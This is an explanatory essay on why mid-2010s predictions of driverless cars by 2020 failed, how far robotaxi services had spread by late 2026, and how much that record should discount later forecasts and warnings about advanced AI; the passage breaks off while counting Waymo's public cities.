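# Missed self-driving timelines and the credibility of later AI warnings

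## What was promised for 2020 and what happened

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do the work of a human driver. In the mid-2010s, carmakers, technology companies and newspapers said such cars would be common by about 2020. But at the end of that year, an ordinary American could hail a car with nobody at the wheel only in one part of greater Phoenix, Arizona. Sceptics now cite the episode against people who say that advanced AI is close or dangerous. They argue that confident, well-informed people got the date of one AI product badly wrong, so there is little reason to believe the next confident statement. Whether that follows depends a good deal on who made the predictions about cars, exactly what they said, and what arrived instead.

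The optimism had some basis, because early progress was fast enough that extrapolating from it could put self-driving cars on the road well before 2020. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) recounts how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a prize in 2004 for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of desert. None of the 15 entries finished, and the best covered about seven miles. A team from Stanford University won the rerun a year later. By 2007 the contest had moved to a 60-mile urban course on which vehicles had to obey traffic law and merge with other cars. Google hired people from the Stanford team in 2009 and began the project it later renamed Waymo.

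### Levels of automation and kinds of statement

SAE International, a body that sets engineering standards for vehicles, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A **Level 4** car needs no human driver within set places and conditions, such as a mapped district in fair weather. If something goes wrong there, the car must bring itself to a safe stop even if nobody responds. A **Level 5** car, which no company offers, needs no human driver anywhere a person could drive.

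A **robotaxi** is a taxi that carries passengers with no human driver, and every robotaxi now in service is a Level 4 vehicle. The difference between Level 4 and Level 5, the top level, is easy to miss in a headline because people call both "fully self-driving". A Level 4 service can start in one suburb and expand street by street, while a Level 5 car must handle all roads and conditions from its first day.

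People also made different kinds of statements about these cars. A **forecast** is a statement of how likely an event is by a given date. A **promise** is a date announced by someone who is building or selling the product and gains from being believed. A **warning** is a statement that a harm may occur, made so that people prevent it.

Driverless cars drew warnings as well as promises. Vice reported that Jennifer Homendy, head of the US National Transportation Safety Board, said in September 2021 that Tesla should deal with basic safety issues before extending its "Full Self-Driving" software to more city streets, and that she called the product's name "misleading and irresponsible". Homendy set no date, and if Tesla had dealt with the issues and nobody had been hurt, that would not have proved her wrong. A promise of a million robotaxis next year is much easier to check, because someone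 can count the robotaxis when the year is over.

### Ten statements and how they turned out

Most readers know the best-known statements from later round-ups, which shorten them. The versions below come from the original occasion where there is a clear one, and each outcome is assessed against the statement's own wording.

| Speaker | Occasion | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | Signing of California's driverless-car law, September 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within a number of years one could count on one hand | September 2017 | Missed by three years if the car must have no driver. From April 2017 selected Phoenix residents rode with a Waymo employee at the wheel |
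| Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project | TED talk, March 2015 | His team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son would not get a driving licence in four and a half years | Autumn 2019 | Missed. The general public could not yet hail a driverless car |
| Wang Jing, senior vice-president of the Chinese technology company Baidu | Announcement, 2015 | Baidu would offer self-driving cars to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Missed. Baidu came to sell rides, not cars |
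| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | Interview with *Fortune*, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Missed. Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver |
| *Business Insider* | Market forecast, 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | Missed as most readers understood it. The figure included partly automated cars, which makes it hard to score |
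| Ford | Company announcement, August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 car, without steering wheel or pedals, at work in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing fleet | 2021 | Missed. Ford's partner Argo AI was carrying Lyft passengers in Miami that December, with safety drivers |
| John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft | Essay on Medium, September 2016 | Fully autonomous cars would provide the majority of Lyft's rides within five years | September 2021 | Missed by a very wide margin |
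| Musk | Call with reporters, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch of the controls | End of 2017 | Missed. Tesla made no such drive by then |
| General Motors | Company announcement, January 2018 | A production car with no steering wheel or pedals, ready for service | 2019 | Missed. GM's Cruise unit postponed its launch in July 2019 |
| Musk | Tesla investor event, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed. Tesla had none |

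None of the ten came true as its audience would have understood it, but they failed in different ways, and some of the differences are large.

Later accounts blur Ford's prediction most often. Rinehart writes that GM said it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019 and that Ford predicted the same for 2021, which suggests a car the public could buy. Ford meant fleet cars working inside a predefined area, and it expected sales to the public to come several years later. Ford never put such a car into service, so its prediction still failed. But the prediction was about Level 4, and it was close to what the technology could do, because by Ford's deadline another company was already running a driverless taxi service in a bounded area, using cars that kept their steering wheels.

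Musk's statements were wrong by much more. "Complete autonomy" describes Level 5 or something near it, and nine years after the deadline the software Tesla sells to ordinary drivers still has "Supervised" in its name. In 2016 Tesla also published a video of a car that seemed to drive itself. According to Rinehart, a former Tesla engineer later testified that he had helped stage the video with Musk's full knowledge, and that the car had crashed. Vice reported that Musk conceded in July 2021 that general self-driving was a hard problem and that he "didn't expect it to be so hard". He kept naming dates. In 2023 he called himself "the boy who cried FSD" (Full Self-Driving), but also said the software would probably be better than a human by the end of the year.

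The problem with Brin's and Urmson's statements is loose wording. Brin spoke of people *experiencing* the cars, and by 2017 a few hundred people in Phoenix could say they had, though with a Waymo employee ready to take the wheel. Urmson was describing an ambition in a talk, using his son as the illustration. His remarks a year later, in Austin in March 2016, were much more careful and have held up well. He said that newspapers put the arrival of self-driving cars anywhere from three to thirty years away, and that the truth was a bit of both because some places would get them long before others.

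The figure of 10 million cars is hard to score because its terms weren't defined beforehand. Gizmodo noted in 2021 that *Business Insider* had hedged by saying that not all of the 10 million would be fully autonomous. If a car that keeps its lane and its distance counts, the number may have been about right. If the car has to drive itself, the number was wrong by a factor of many thousands. A forecast needs resolution criteria, meaning rules fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true, and this one had none that a reader of the headline could see. In the same forecast, *Business Insider* made a false prediction that was clear enough to score. It predicted that cars able to go from one point to another in the full range of road situations, without any help from the driver, would debut in 2019.

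Lists of failed predictions sometimes include ones that missed only narrowly. Rinehart includes Toyota and Honda among the companies that said they would produce self-driving cars by 2020. Toyota's plan was for highway driving. Honda's target, set in 2017, was a Level 3 car by 2020, and it put one on the market in March 2021, about three months late, as Gizmodo pointed out. Gizmodo also found a 2017 report in which the consulting firm McKinsey expected Level 4 vehicles within about five years, at first only for particular uses and in particular places, and cautioned that validating them might take years. A reader in 2017 could therefore have found a sober forecast, but more prominent ones were more optimistic. *The Guardian* told its readers that from 2020 they would be permanent back-seat drivers, and the World Economic Forum had estimated that driverless vehicles would bring $3.1 trillion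 in benefits to society by 2021.

### What came instead

In 2015 Google's project gave what Waymo describes as the world's first fully driverless ride on public roads, but the company did not open such rides to everyone until 2020. In March 2018 a test car belonging to a competitor, the ride-hailing company Uber, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to monitor it. Federal investigators found that she had been watching television on her phone, and that Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Rinehart calls Herzberg's death the first known death involving a fully autonomous vehicle. The car was not a robotaxi, since it carried no passengers and had a person in the driver's seat.

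In October 2020 Waymo became the first company to offer the public a driverless service. This was within the optimists' timeline, but the service was very different from what they had described. Vice reported in 2021 that the cars kept to an area of 130 square kilometres near Phoenix, which Waymo had carefully mapped to minimize surprises. Support vehicles roamed the same streets, staff in a nearby office were ready to help at places such as construction sites, and a car might shut down and wait in very bad weather.

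Most of Waymo's American rivals gave up over the next four years. Uber handed off its self-driving unit in 2020, and Lyft did the same in 2021, the year Zimmer had expected most of its rides to be autonomous. Argo AI, a start-up backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022 after both companies withdrew. Several of the companies that had made the promises had quit before the technology began to spread.

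GM's subsidiary Cruise lasted longest. GM had promised a car without a steering wheel for 2019, but Cruise began carrying the public in San Francisco in 2022, in driverless cars that still had steering wheels. In October 2023 a human driver's car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, which left it without a robotaxi service.

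Waymo kept expanding into new areas, and in 2024 it opened its San Francisco service to everyone. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In November 2025, Waymo began taking passengers onto freeways in California. Baidu began charging for rides with nobody in the driver's seat in 2022, in the Chinese cities of Wuhan and Chongqing. Tesla launched a trial in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car.

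### Where things stand in December 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. The number of cities it serves depends on how one draws the boundaries. Published counts are 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) and 15 (Hong). The newest, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, opened in September. Since October, anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio has been able to download the app and ride, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

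The company reports more than half a million rides a week, up from about 400,000 in February. It does not publish fleet sizes by city, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown that adds up to at least 3,800 cars, about 1,200 of them in the San Francisco area. Herger's estimate of 4 million trips a month is hard to reconcile with the company's weekly figure, which works out to a little over 2 million a month. The operating areas in the Bloomberg breakdown total roughly 1,600 square miles. Denver is the only city listed that has a hard winter.

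California has the firmest numbers, because operators must file them with the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports these results from the filing for July to September 2026:

- Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, its busiest month in the state and 50 percent above September 2025. That is about 357,000 a week.
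- The quarter as a whole came to 4.08 million rides, 3 percent fewer than the quarter before, after a weak July and August.
- The cars drove 33.3 million miles, and for 47.9 percent of those miles they had no rider aboard.
- Remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, or about four times for every hundred rides.

If the national total is a little over half a million rides a week, roughly two thirds of Waymo's rides are in one state. The last item in the list also qualifies the word "driverless", because nobody sits at the wheel but people in an office still sort out many awkward situations.

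Waymo's growth has been uneven. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered an active construction closure and one tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, its second such pause this year. Rides on ordinary streets continue. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June. The service also appears to be unprofitable. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

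Tesla's position is harder to establish because the available counts measure different things. According to 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务*, a report in China's *National Business Daily*, Musk planned to start with 10 to 20 cars in Austin and reach 500 by the end of 2025. Tesla opened rides without a safety monitor to the public in January 2026, and in June it had about 20 cars operating without one. At that point, Texas had 42 registered robotaxis from Tesla and 577 from Waymo.

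The figures reported in the autumn were much larger, but there is some reason to be wary of them. On December 2, Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. The article also cited a fleet count of more than 1,300 vehicles from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies partly on crowd-sourced sightings. Tesla did not say whether the miles included supervised driving. They probably do, since Tesla's figure for unsupervised miles was only one million in September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. A fleet count can also include cars that are not in service. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, found just eight active vehicles in Austin over one week in September.

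Still, Tesla does now run robotaxis. Its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla says it will start in Miami on December 10. If the figure of 1,300 is accurate, the company has about one robotaxi for every 770 that Musk promised for 2020.

Baidu's Apollo Go is the biggest robotaxi service in China. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an account of Baidu's third-quarter results, reports that Apollo Go was present in 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the quarter, bringing its total to more than 390 million. In some of these cities it is only testing, including London and Hong Kong, where it runs driverless tests on the airport island. In Dubai it has a commercial service with no one at the wheel, and it doubled its fleet there during the quarter. The quarter's distance is about 21 million miles, well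 under Waymo's, and Baidu does not say how much of it was driven with no one in the driver's seat. Other Chinese companies, including Pony.ai and WeRide, also run robotaxis.

All of this is a tiny part of the driving people do. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year by the Federal Highway Administration's count, or about 825 billion a quarter, so Waymo's share is about one mile in 16,500. Adding every mile Tesla has ever claimed to a single quarter would raise that only to about one in 14,000. In California, where people drive about 80 billion miles a quarter, Waymo's cars account for about one mile in 2,400, and the car is empty for nearly half of those miles.

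## The case for discounting AI warnings

People who bring up driverless cars in arguments about AI are often just scoring a point, but there is a serious argument underneath. It goes roughly like this:

1. Driving is easier than general intelligence. A machine that could do everything a person can do could also drive.
2. People who knew driverless cars well, with billions of dollars at stake, misjudged their arrival by many years.
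3. The cause of their mistake was a general one. They saw a good demonstration and took it for something close to a reliable product.
4. People who expect powerful AI soon are also looking at good demonstrations. So their timelines (their estimates of when the technology will arrive) deserve a discount, and so do warnings that rest on those timelines.

The argument depends on the mistake having been honest. If only Elon Musk had got the date wrong, that would be a reason to distrust Musk and nobody else. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025), Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who wasn't selling cars, describes making the same mistake. He began covering the self-driving industry more closely in 2017 because he believed large-scale commercial use was near, and he was excited when Fiat Chrysler announced in May 2018 that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. Waymo's entire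 fleet today is about 6 percent of the size of that order.

Lee wrote in January 2025 that the mood in the AI industry felt a lot like the mood in the self-driving industry in 2018. That similarity is weak evidence by itself, since successful booms presumably feel much the same to the people in them.

### Driving as a lower bound

The premise that driving is the easier problem comes most directly from Rodney Brooks's May 2019 blog post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*. Brooks, a roboticist who ran a laboratory at MIT and co-founded iRobot, used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a machine with human-level abilities. He reasoned that such a machine should be able to drive, so AGI would not arrive before self-driving cars. Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's car project, had just said that driverless cars would spread over the next 30 to 50 years. If Urmson was right, Brooks argued,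 AGI was at least that far off.

In a reply to readers, Brooks argued more formally that A is a strict superset of B and B will take decades, so A will take at least as long. He contrasted this with the optimism of the time. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37 percent of survey respondents expected it within five to ten years. Eighteen researchers gave dates for a book by Martin Ford, and the average was 2099. Brooks, one of the eighteen, had said 2200 and later wished he had said 2300.

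Brooks's logic is valid, but the number he used is doubtful. One of his readers quoted Urmson's interviews at greater length, showing that Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that the 30 to 50 years referred to Level 5, the highest grade of automation. Even so, he was comparing how long a technology takes to spread across a country, or to reach its highest grade, with other people's guesses about when a machine with a certain ability would first exist. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public 17 months after he wrote. Brooks was right about scale, since he ruled out tens of thousands of cars without safety drivers by 2021, and Waymo still doesn't have that many.

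In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) call self-driving AI "child's play" compared with AGI. They point out that baby animals and insects can cross unfamiliar ground without bumping into things, and that people have taught orangutans, rats and goldfish to steer vehicles to some extent.

Machines find different things easy than animals do. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things a one-year-old can do, such as seeing and moving about. Moravec attributed this to evolution, which spent about a billion years on perception and movement and only recently added a thin layer of deliberate reasoning. Driving relies heavily on perception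 and movement, so it may be one of the later human abilities for machines to match. AI systems now prove long-open mathematical theorems, although no car can drive itself everywhere.

Sceptics tend to cite Brooks and Mitchell together, but their arguments support different conclusions here. Brooks's lower bound holds only for a machine that can do everything a person can, so it doesn't cover one that is superhuman at software and research but hopeless at driving on an icy road. Some of the more worrying forecasts concern machines of that sort.

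### How badly informed people misjudged it

There is strong evidence that predictions about self-driving were widely wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 of them, the first of which was made in 1940 and gave 1960 as the date. They grade 27 as over-optimistic, and in 2023 it was too early to grade the other four. The industry had spent about $100 billion over the decade before they wrote. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, keeps a similar list of 20 predictions that executives made until about 2017. By his reading, none of the 18 that had come due by the end of 2025 had come true.

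Neither list is a random sample, and eight of the 31 rows are Musk's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also note that some of the failures would count as successes if a pilot taxi service were enough. That caveat also applies to a forecast Allyn-Feuer cites as a credential. He reports having said in print in 2016 that Level 4 cars would be neither on the market nor near it by 2021, and counts this as a hit. He was right about the carmakers but too pessimistic about the technology, since Waymo's Level 4 service in Phoenix had opened by then.

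Failed predictions about AI also long predate the companies that made the recent ones. Mitchell opens with the missed promises for 2020, then quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1984 imagined AI funding collapsing in five years' time "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". About five years later the field did enter an "AI winter", a period when money and interest dry up, and when Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990 she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. Even earlier, in 1960, Herbert Simon said that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do.

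A long record of premature optimism counts against the next optimist, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn that experts have dismissed real technologies about as confidently as they have promised imaginary ones. They recall a 1920 editorial in which the *New York Times* declared spaceflight impossible.

### Why a good demonstration misleads

The argument depends most on its claim about why driverless cars were late. If the cause was peculiar to roads, the delay has little bearing on AI in general. Mitchell traces the optimism to four fallacies, which are habits of thought that apply to any AI system.

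The first is to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus likened this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The second is to assume that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. The third is what McDermott called "wishful mnemonics". Researchers give a program or a test a name such as "reading comprehension", and people who see a high score conclude that the machine comprehends what it reads, when it may have learned a statistical shortcut that works only on that test. The fourth is to suppose that intelligence is entirely in the brain and that a machine could have it without a body.

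These would explain why a demonstration impresses people too much, but not how large the mistake is. The best guide to its size is Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalled riding around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close.

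Karpathy explains the wait that followed as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine. At 99 percent it has two, at 99.9 percent three, and each further nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. Karpathy claims that each nine takes about the same amount of work as the one before. Suppose a car completes nine drives out of ten without trouble, and a sellable product may fail only once in 100,000 drives. The car has one of the five nines it needs, so its makers have done a fifth of the work, even though it looks 90 percent finished.

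Karpathy thought his team got through two or three nines in five years. In the late 2010s Uber wanted its safety drivers to take over no more than once every 13 miles, and it was falling well short. Patel put the human rate at one mistake every 400,000 miles. Closing that gap requires an improvement of about 31,000 times, or four and a half nines, which at Karpathy's pace takes between seven and a half and eleven years. This rough calculation mixes companies and kinds of failure, and it assumes constant effort per nine, which is an engineer's impression that nobody has measured carefully. But it gives a delay of about the right length without assuming that anyone was stupid or dishonest.

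### Proving that the car is safe

Building a reliable car is one problem and showing that it is reliable is another. Nidhi Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how much test driving the proof would take. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Let R be the chance of getting through one mile without a death, which at that rate is 0.9999999891. The chance of getting through n miles without one is R multiplied by itself n times. To be 95 percent confident that a car is no deadlier than a human driver, n has to be large enough that a car at the human rate would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

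n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(R) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, or twelve and a half years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20 percent, if the true rate is near the human one, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

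Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, with no deaths, when Kalra and Paddock wrote. By their formula, a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would have had a 98.6 percent chance of driving that far without a death, and a car ten times as deadly would have had an 87 percent chance. The lack of deaths was therefore almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. The fleet's record was better evidence about injuries, which are some 70 times more common and need only about four million miles without one.

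Waymo passed 275 million driverless miles this year, a decade after the report. That alone doesn't prove its cars match human drivers' fatality rate, because the formula requires a record with no deaths, and Kalra and Paddock's benchmark covers every road in the country, while Waymo chooses where it operates. Waymo opened to the public without waiting for that proof. The calculation limits how soon anyone can be sure a car is safe enough, but it delays the car's arrival only if companies or regulators insist on being sure, as they partly did with self-driving cars.

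The later nines of reliability depend on handling a long tail of odd situations. San Francisco had a large power cut on December 20, 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and that day they encountered more than 7,000 dark signals. The requests piled up and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks, who lives in the city, describes a smaller case outside his house. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back, and each time he forced the car back by walking straight at it.

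### Does the same gap exist elsewhere in AI?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Seven years later, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that radiologists used AI tools regularly but were in short supply, and that job postings for them had been rising. They quote the founder of a radiology AI company, who said this was because radiologists can recognise a rare condition after seeing a single example, and nobody knew how to build a model that could.

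Their other case is a chatbot that a nonprofit set up to counsel people with eating disorders. It gave advice that would have made anorexia worse, and the nonprofit shut it down within days. The nonprofit said it had seen no such advice in thousands of test conversations.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also explain why AI learns some tasks quickly and others slowly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could play 44 million games in nine hours to learn chess because a simulated move takes almost no time and the rules determine who won. A driving company has to gather much of its experience with real cars on real streets. Many jobs resemble driving in this respect, and one would expect progress on those to be slow.

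Karpathy extends the point to software, where the last nines of reliability also matter because a bug in serious production code can leak the personal data of millions of people. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, calls the 2020 predictions "completely wrong" and sees the same gap between vision and reality in today's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. He sets a stricter standard for safety-critical systems, around one failure in 100 million hours. By the RAND formula, demonstrating that rate would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single machine.

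The obvious reply to this argument is that driving is unusually dependent on reliability. It would be absurd to hold a system that drafts emails to the standard we rightly set for a flight controller. Karpathy concedes a good part of this. "Bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world," he told Patel. The gap between demonstration and product seems to be real in most fields, but its size depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily the system can practise.

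### How large a discount?

Holders of this view seldom give a number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do, which makes it possible to see how much of their scepticism comes from cars. They wrote for a contest that the funder Open Philanthropy held, and they estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043. This means AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour, and that is already running at scale. They name ten things that must all happen, give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

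| What must happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
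| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** |

The contest's judges put the chance somewhere between 10 and 45 percent.

Self-driving enters mainly as evidence about the algorithms, alongside radiology, walking robots and a failed attempt to simulate a worm with 302 neurons. The paper cites this history as making it hard to go as high as 80 percent. Discarding all of it and setting the first row to 100 percent raises the total from 0.4 to 0.67 percent. Setting the second row to 100 percent as well, since slow real-world practice is part of the driving story, brings it to 1.7 percent. The estimate depends far more on the price of computing and the multiplication of ten uncertain steps than on self-driving's record. On the paper's own figures, the driverless-car failure and the other examples justify cutting a probability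 by somewhat less than half, which is a real discount but far too small to make a live possibility negligible.

### Claims that events have overtaken

The sceptics made predictions too, and several now look wrong. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described robotaxi sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered the cars off the streets. Cruise had lost its permits, but Waymo kept expanding. The article also quoted Brooks saying that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". Nearly three years later, no winter has come and investment has grown enormously.

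Brooks deserves credit for dating his predictions and reviewing them every year. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like one, eight years early. But he files it under "hemming and hawing", a category for things that seem to have happened while people still help behind the scenes. He has a point, because the companies did promise cars that needed no help. But he goes too far when he says that remote staff are believed to step in every few miles. Waymo's California filing for the third quarter of 2026 works out to one assisted stop per 206 miles, though it may leave out help given to moving cars.

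In January Brooks also called Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel "years away from any realistic deployment", and by the autumn a small number of them were carrying passengers in Texas. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his latest update, from mid-2026, is fairer to the industry. He now counts services with remote helpers as driverless when judging his prediction that fewer than 50 big American cities will have driverless taxis before 2028. Waymo operates in about 15, so he will almost certainly be right.

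The claims about AI in general have held up less well. In 2021 Mitchell wrote that deep-learning systems often could not apply what they had learned to new tasks. A single model now translates, writes programs and analyses documents without separate training for each. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that the field had "comprehensively failed" to make AI drivers, although they allowed in a footnote that self-driving might succeed commercially this decade. Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents could not yet do the work of an employee or an intern because "they just don't work", and he expected the fix to take about a decade. Fourteen months later, coding agents regularly complete jobs that would take a skilled programmer a full day. Sifakis described agents that can book a restaurant table or summarise a document, but agents could already do more than that when he published his description.

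The claims that have held up are mostly about physical machines. Brooks, who founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, reported in mid-2026 that nobody had shown, even in a laboratory, a robot able to get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps in it. The lesson from driverless cars has therefore been a fairly good guide to robotics but a fairly poor one to software. Timelines that need machines to do physical work deserve a much larger discount than those that need only software. AI forecasts also now have scores of their own, which are better evidence than an analogy with cars.

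### Late is not the same as safe

The argument concerns when powerful AI will arrive, and it bears on how dangerous that AI would be only through the date. Brooks writes that if AGI is a long way off, nobody can say anything sensible today about the threats it might pose. That is a separate claim about the limits of foresight, and the history of driverless cars does little to support it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose published estimates are among the most sceptical of short timelines, agree that AGI is a potential threat to human existence and "worth worrying about today". They think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

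An invented example shows how the discount works. Suppose someone puts the chance of powerful AI within five years at 50 percent, and the chance of disaster if it comes at 10 percent. The risk of disaster from AI that arrives in that period is then 5 percent. A listener who remembers the missed robotaxi deadlines and halves the first number gets 2.5 percent. The 10 percent stays the same, because those missed deadlines aren't evidence about how dangerous powerful AI would be. The listener now expects more time, which is a reason to prepare differently and perhaps less frantically. But people who have heard too many early dates may not prepare at all, which is Gary Marcus's concern when he talks about crying wolf.

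Some warnings don't depend on a timeline, and the sceptics' own account of demonstrations and products supports them. When a Tesla enthusiast offered Brooks a ride on Autopilot in 2019 to show him how far the technology had come, Brooks replied that he already knew very well, and advised the man to keep his hands on the wheel. If impressive systems keep failing in rare and unforeseen ways, releasing them because a demonstration went well will hurt people, as the eating-disorder chatbot could have done.

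## The case for giving the failure little weight

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, lost a bet on driverless cars and now warns that AI could soon take control away from people. That makes him an obvious example for anyone who thinks missed dates discredit AI warnings. He led OpenAI's work on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, and helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. When the bet came due, Christiano admitted the mistake in *Self-driving car bets* (2023) and argued that it should change people's expectations of AI only a little.

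### A bet on ten cities

Early in 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride-sharing in ten US cities by July 2023. Everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen such bets. He put the chance at 60 percent in April 2016, 50 to 60 percent in mid-2017 and less than 50 percent by 2018. At the deadline he could name one city that might qualify, Phoenix.

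Christiano didn't know the field well and had spent only 10 to 20 hours looking into it. He was testing a general principle, that seven years is a long time and people are too confident when they reason from what a technology can't yet do. He now thinks the evidence he had in 2016 justified a probability of 30 to 40 percent, because ten cities is a lot, projects run late, and experts often know of obstacles they can't easily put into words. At 30 percent he would still have been more optimistic than most of the people he asked and would still have lost money, but on fewer bets and at better odds.

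Christiano thinks a forecast of 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60, and the middle of his revised range is 35. By 2023 the technology and regulations were good enough for robotaxis to operate, so when they would reach a tenth city depended on things that could easily have gone differently. Somewhat better technology would have made it happen much sooner, and the pandemic seems to have set ride-hailing back. Christiano's default guess is that events went about as well as one should have expected, so he doesn't blame bad luck. He argues that a seven-year technology forecast needs a wide margin of error in both directions.

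A forecaster who gave self-driving cars a 10 percent chance of meeting the deadline did better on that question than one who gave them 60 percent, though the second has a motive to say both were equally wrong. One outcome can't establish what the right probability was, but what happened after the deadline provides some evidence. If driverless taxis had stayed in Phoenix for another twenty years, even 10 percent would seem too high.

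### When the tenth city opened

A reader asked Christiano in the comments whether he would take the same bet, again at even odds, for July 2028, and he said yes. His median estimate for when the public could hail robotaxis in 10 of the 50 largest US cities was two and a half years away, so he thought the tenth city was as likely to come before January 2026 as after it. He warned that he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements, and he had changed the number within a minute of posting it.

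Waymo usually opens a city first to people on a waiting list and only later to everyone, so the number of cities open to the public depends on whether those with waiting lists count. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article from April, listed six cities where anyone with a smartphone could hail a robotaxi. Waymo opened Nashville to everyone at the end of June, according to Byrom (2026), in *Waymo Cars Back On The Road And Accepting Passengers*. It did the same in Dallas in August, after six months of taking riders from an interest list, and in Houston that same month, according to Taylor (2026), in *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to anyone with the app in Houston*.

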